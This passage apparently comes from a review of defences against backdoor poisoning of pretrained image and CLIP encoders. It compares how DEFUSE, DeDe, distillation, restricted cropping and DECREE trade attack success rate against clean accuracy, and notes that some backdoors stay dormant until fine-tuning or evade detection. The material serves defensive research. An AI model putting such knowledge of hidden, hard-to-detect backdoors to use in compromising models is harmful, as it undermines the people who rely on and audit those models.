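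Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker also corrupts the trusted encoders. With all four trusted encoders clean, the ASR was 0.0% and clean accuracy was 62.5%. Corrupting only SigLIP 2 raised the ASR to 25.7% and cut clean accuracy to 32.7%, while corrupting any one of the other three left the ASR at zero. Corrupting all four gave an ASR of 100%.

DEFUSE can also repair images, by replacing each one with the generator's version.

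| Attack on CLIP | ASR | Accuracy, apparently on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | 95.2% → 8.0% | 0.0% → 22.0% |
| BadCLIP | 88.9% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 28.4% |

More than 70% of the triggered images still get a wrong label even though the ASR is 0.0%, so the defence is not a complete success. *DEFUSE* doesn't report accuracy on clean images after the same treatment, so it is unclear how many of these errors come from the trigger and how many from poor reconstruction by the generator.

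### What an ASR near zero can cost

A classifier that gives every image the same wrong label, other than the attacker's, has an ASR of zero. Chen and colleagues show that defences can produce classifiers close to this. On an encoder attacked with BadEncoder, they adjusted the features of images with increasing strength until DeDe's decoder could rebuild the images from them.

| Adjustment | Clean accuracy | Triggered accuracy | ASR |
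|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| 100 steps, rate 0.7 | 66.9% | 0.2% | 73.3% |
| 100 steps, rate 1 | 47.4% | 0.1% | 22.5% |
| 50 steps, rate 5 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last setting destroys the features, even though it looks best on ASR alone. No setting brought more than 0.2% of triggered images back to their true class.

Defences that change the training show a milder version of the same trade-off. Saha and colleagues distilled a poisoned MoCo v2 encoder, which means training a new encoder to imitate it on clean images. The new encoder never sees the trigger, so it is unlikely to learn the response. False positives fell from 1,683 to 38, an ASR of 0.8%, while clean accuracy fell by about five points. Many users would probably accept that loss.

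Restricting random crops during pre-training lowers clean accuracy much more. It cut Noisy Alignment's ASR from 82.3% to 0.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 66.1% to 42.9%. *CorruptEncoder*'s localized cropping is a similar defence that takes both crops from nearby parts of the image, so that one is less likely to show only the trigger and the other only the object. The paper reports that this makes poisoning less effective but also makes the encoder less useful. Contrastive training needs varied crops to learn good features, and these poisoning attacks rely on the same variety.

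Only someone who trains the encoder can change the cropping, so a person who downloads a finished encoder is limited to distillation, feature repair or a filter.

### Whether a low ASR means the backdoor is gone

BackdoorIDS and the Platonic Defense don't change the encoder's weights, so the backdoor is still there. Their ASRs are for the encoder and the defence together, and anyone who reuses the encoder without the defence gets the original ASR of up to 100%.

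When a defence does change the encoder, a low ASR on one dataset may only mean that the classifier now assigns triggered images to a class the attacker didn't choose, as with BadEncoder's second truck photo. The attack could still reach its target class on another task with different class boundaries. Triggered accuracy that stays low after the defence would be a sign of this.

A stronger test would score one defended encoder on several downstream tasks, both frozen and fine-tuned, since a backdoor such as Poison-then-Hide's can stay dormant until the user fine-tunes the encoder. The 2026 defence papers don't do this in their main experiments. Huang and colleagues used four datasets but tested each attack on only one, and the other two papers scored their defences on ImageNet or a subset of it. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* comes closer because it scores a single backdoored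 CLIP encoder on several datasets.

DECREE needs no labels, so it could supplement such a test after a defence that changes the encoder. If a pattern covering less than a tenth of the image still makes the encoder produce similar features for all images, the backdoor has probably survived, even if the ASR is low on the tasks tried so far. If DECREE finds no such pattern, a backdoor like DRUPE's could still be present.
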